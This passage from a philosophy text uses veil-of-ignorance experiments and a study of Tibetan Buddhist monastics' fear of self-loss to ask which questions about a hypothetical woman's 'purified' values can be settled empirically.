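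The gap between 66 and 30 per cent may come partly from how the procedure sorted people, so it does not show that the veil made people fairer to that extent. Many of those who knew they had a poor field and chose to help the worst off presumably did so because it benefited them. When they moved to a better field and changed their minds, they were still choosing what helped them. Nobody behind the veil could choose on that basis, so those who chose to help the worst off there probably included more people who already cared about fairness. Some of the gap may be a real effect of the veil on people's thinking, since participants were randomly assigned to it and those behind it mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choice.

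The people who had chosen behind the veil to collect as many trees as possible had been just as ignorant of their position, but only 29 per cent of them kept their choice when it stopped benefiting them, about the same as among people who had never been behind the veil. So choosing impartially does not by itself lead people to stand by their choice. Their reasons seem to matter, because participants who had explained their choice in terms of fairness were considerably more likely to keep it.

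This is modestly encouraging for Anna. Suppose she had to choose a rule about rents without knowing whether she would be the landlord or the tenant, and chose rent control because it seemed fair. She might well stand by it after learning that she owns the flat. She would then accept, knowing her stake, a judgment she had reached without considering it, and she could hardly say the judgment was someone else's.

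But participants risked little. The bonus for harvesting was at most £1.50, and the second choice was hypothetical. The first two studies took about eleven minutes on average, a short time for reaching what Rawls called reflective equilibrium. About a third of those who had chosen to help the worst off still changed their minds when that choice was to their disadvantage. In the studies that used abstract labels, or told participants that the other players were bots, the veil had no detectable effect on whether people kept their choice. Those who kept it had only accepted a fair rule for sharing an assistant's help. Nobody had asked them to love their children less, and they may have wanted their own bonus as much as before.

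### Monks who deny that they have a lasting self

Tibetan Buddhist monks and nuns spend years studying a view of the self much like Parfit's, so they seem a good group to test for the weaker self-concern he reported. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) compared them with lay Tibetans living in India, Buddhists from Bhutan, Indian Hindus, and Christian and nonreligious Americans.

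The monastics did profess the doctrine that there is no enduring self. When the researchers asked 520 people how much they would resemble their future selves, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same), Americans gave an average of 79 and monastics gave 6. When asked about five years ahead, every monastic answered 0. Ninety-five per cent of them said they coped with the thought of death by reminding themselves that no self stays the same anyway.

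Buddhist doctrine did not seem to relieve monastics of the fear it is supposed to cure, that of the self's destruction. On a scale from 1 to 7 for this fear, which 1,585 people completed, monastics averaged 5.7, while the averages for all the other groups lay between 3.0 and 3.6. When the researchers asked thirty Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer, they put the ideal at 2.2. The monastics stood out only in this kind of fear. Their fear of death as a whole was not unusual, because the questionnaire also covers worries such as what will happen to one's family.

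The researchers also measured generosity. They asked 1,181 people to imagine having six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six months more. They could keep it or give it to a stranger, whose life it would extend by between a month and more than five years. Among the monastics, 72 per cent said they would keep the medicine no matter how much longer it would let the stranger live, compared with between 26 and 34 per cent of the Hindus, Christians and nonreligious Americans.

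Nichols and colleagues consider several explanations. The monastics may have been more honest than everyone else, although there is no reason to think so. They may have thought that a monk's extra months would do more good than a stranger's extra years. Nichols and colleagues favour the explanation that memory sustains a sense of being the same person, whatever one's philosophy. Someone who remembers her first kiss remembers it as something that happened to her. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate clinging to the self, which they think only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators, and all came from one branch of Buddhism, so a study of people who had meditated for decades might have different results. The comparison also doesn't show whether the doctrine made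 anyone more afraid, since people who are already afraid of death may be more likely to enter a monastery.

Even so, if a theorist removed Anna's worry about her old age because she would accept Parfit's arguments, he would be relying on his view of what it is rational for her to feel. He couldn't claim to be predicting what she would feel.

### Which questions about Anna are empirical

Some of philosophers' claims about purified values are predictions that studies like these can test. Whether people wish to be less selfish is a factual question, and so is whether they would recognize and accept an impartial rule after living with it. If a theorist says that Anna would come to care about all children equally once she had met enough of them, a psychologist could follow parents who had met a great many. Whether different people's purified values would still differ is also partly a factual question,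 at least if real people can go through the purification.

Whether a value belongs to Anna's real self is a different sort of question. If everyone agreed that the impartial Anna was the real one, this would show how people use the phrase "true self", and ordinary use is arguably the best guide to what the phrase means. But ordinary use seems to vary with the speaker's moral opinions. If the meaning varies with them too, a liberal and a conservative can give opposite answers about the true self of the man who desires other men and both be right, and telling Anna's trustee to follow her true self amounts to telling him to follow his own conscience.

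Whether a concern is Anna's own is only partly an empirical question. A psychologist could find out whether she wants to be moved by it, whether she would defend it when calm, and how she would react to learning where it came from. But experiments can't settle whether Frankfurt, Watson or Christman is right about which of these facts makes the concern hers.

Most of these studies also report averages, but the trustee has to act for one woman. If he learned that nine mothers in ten would refuse to give away their daughters' school fees, he would have reason to expect Anna to refuse too, but he would still have to find out whether she was an exception.
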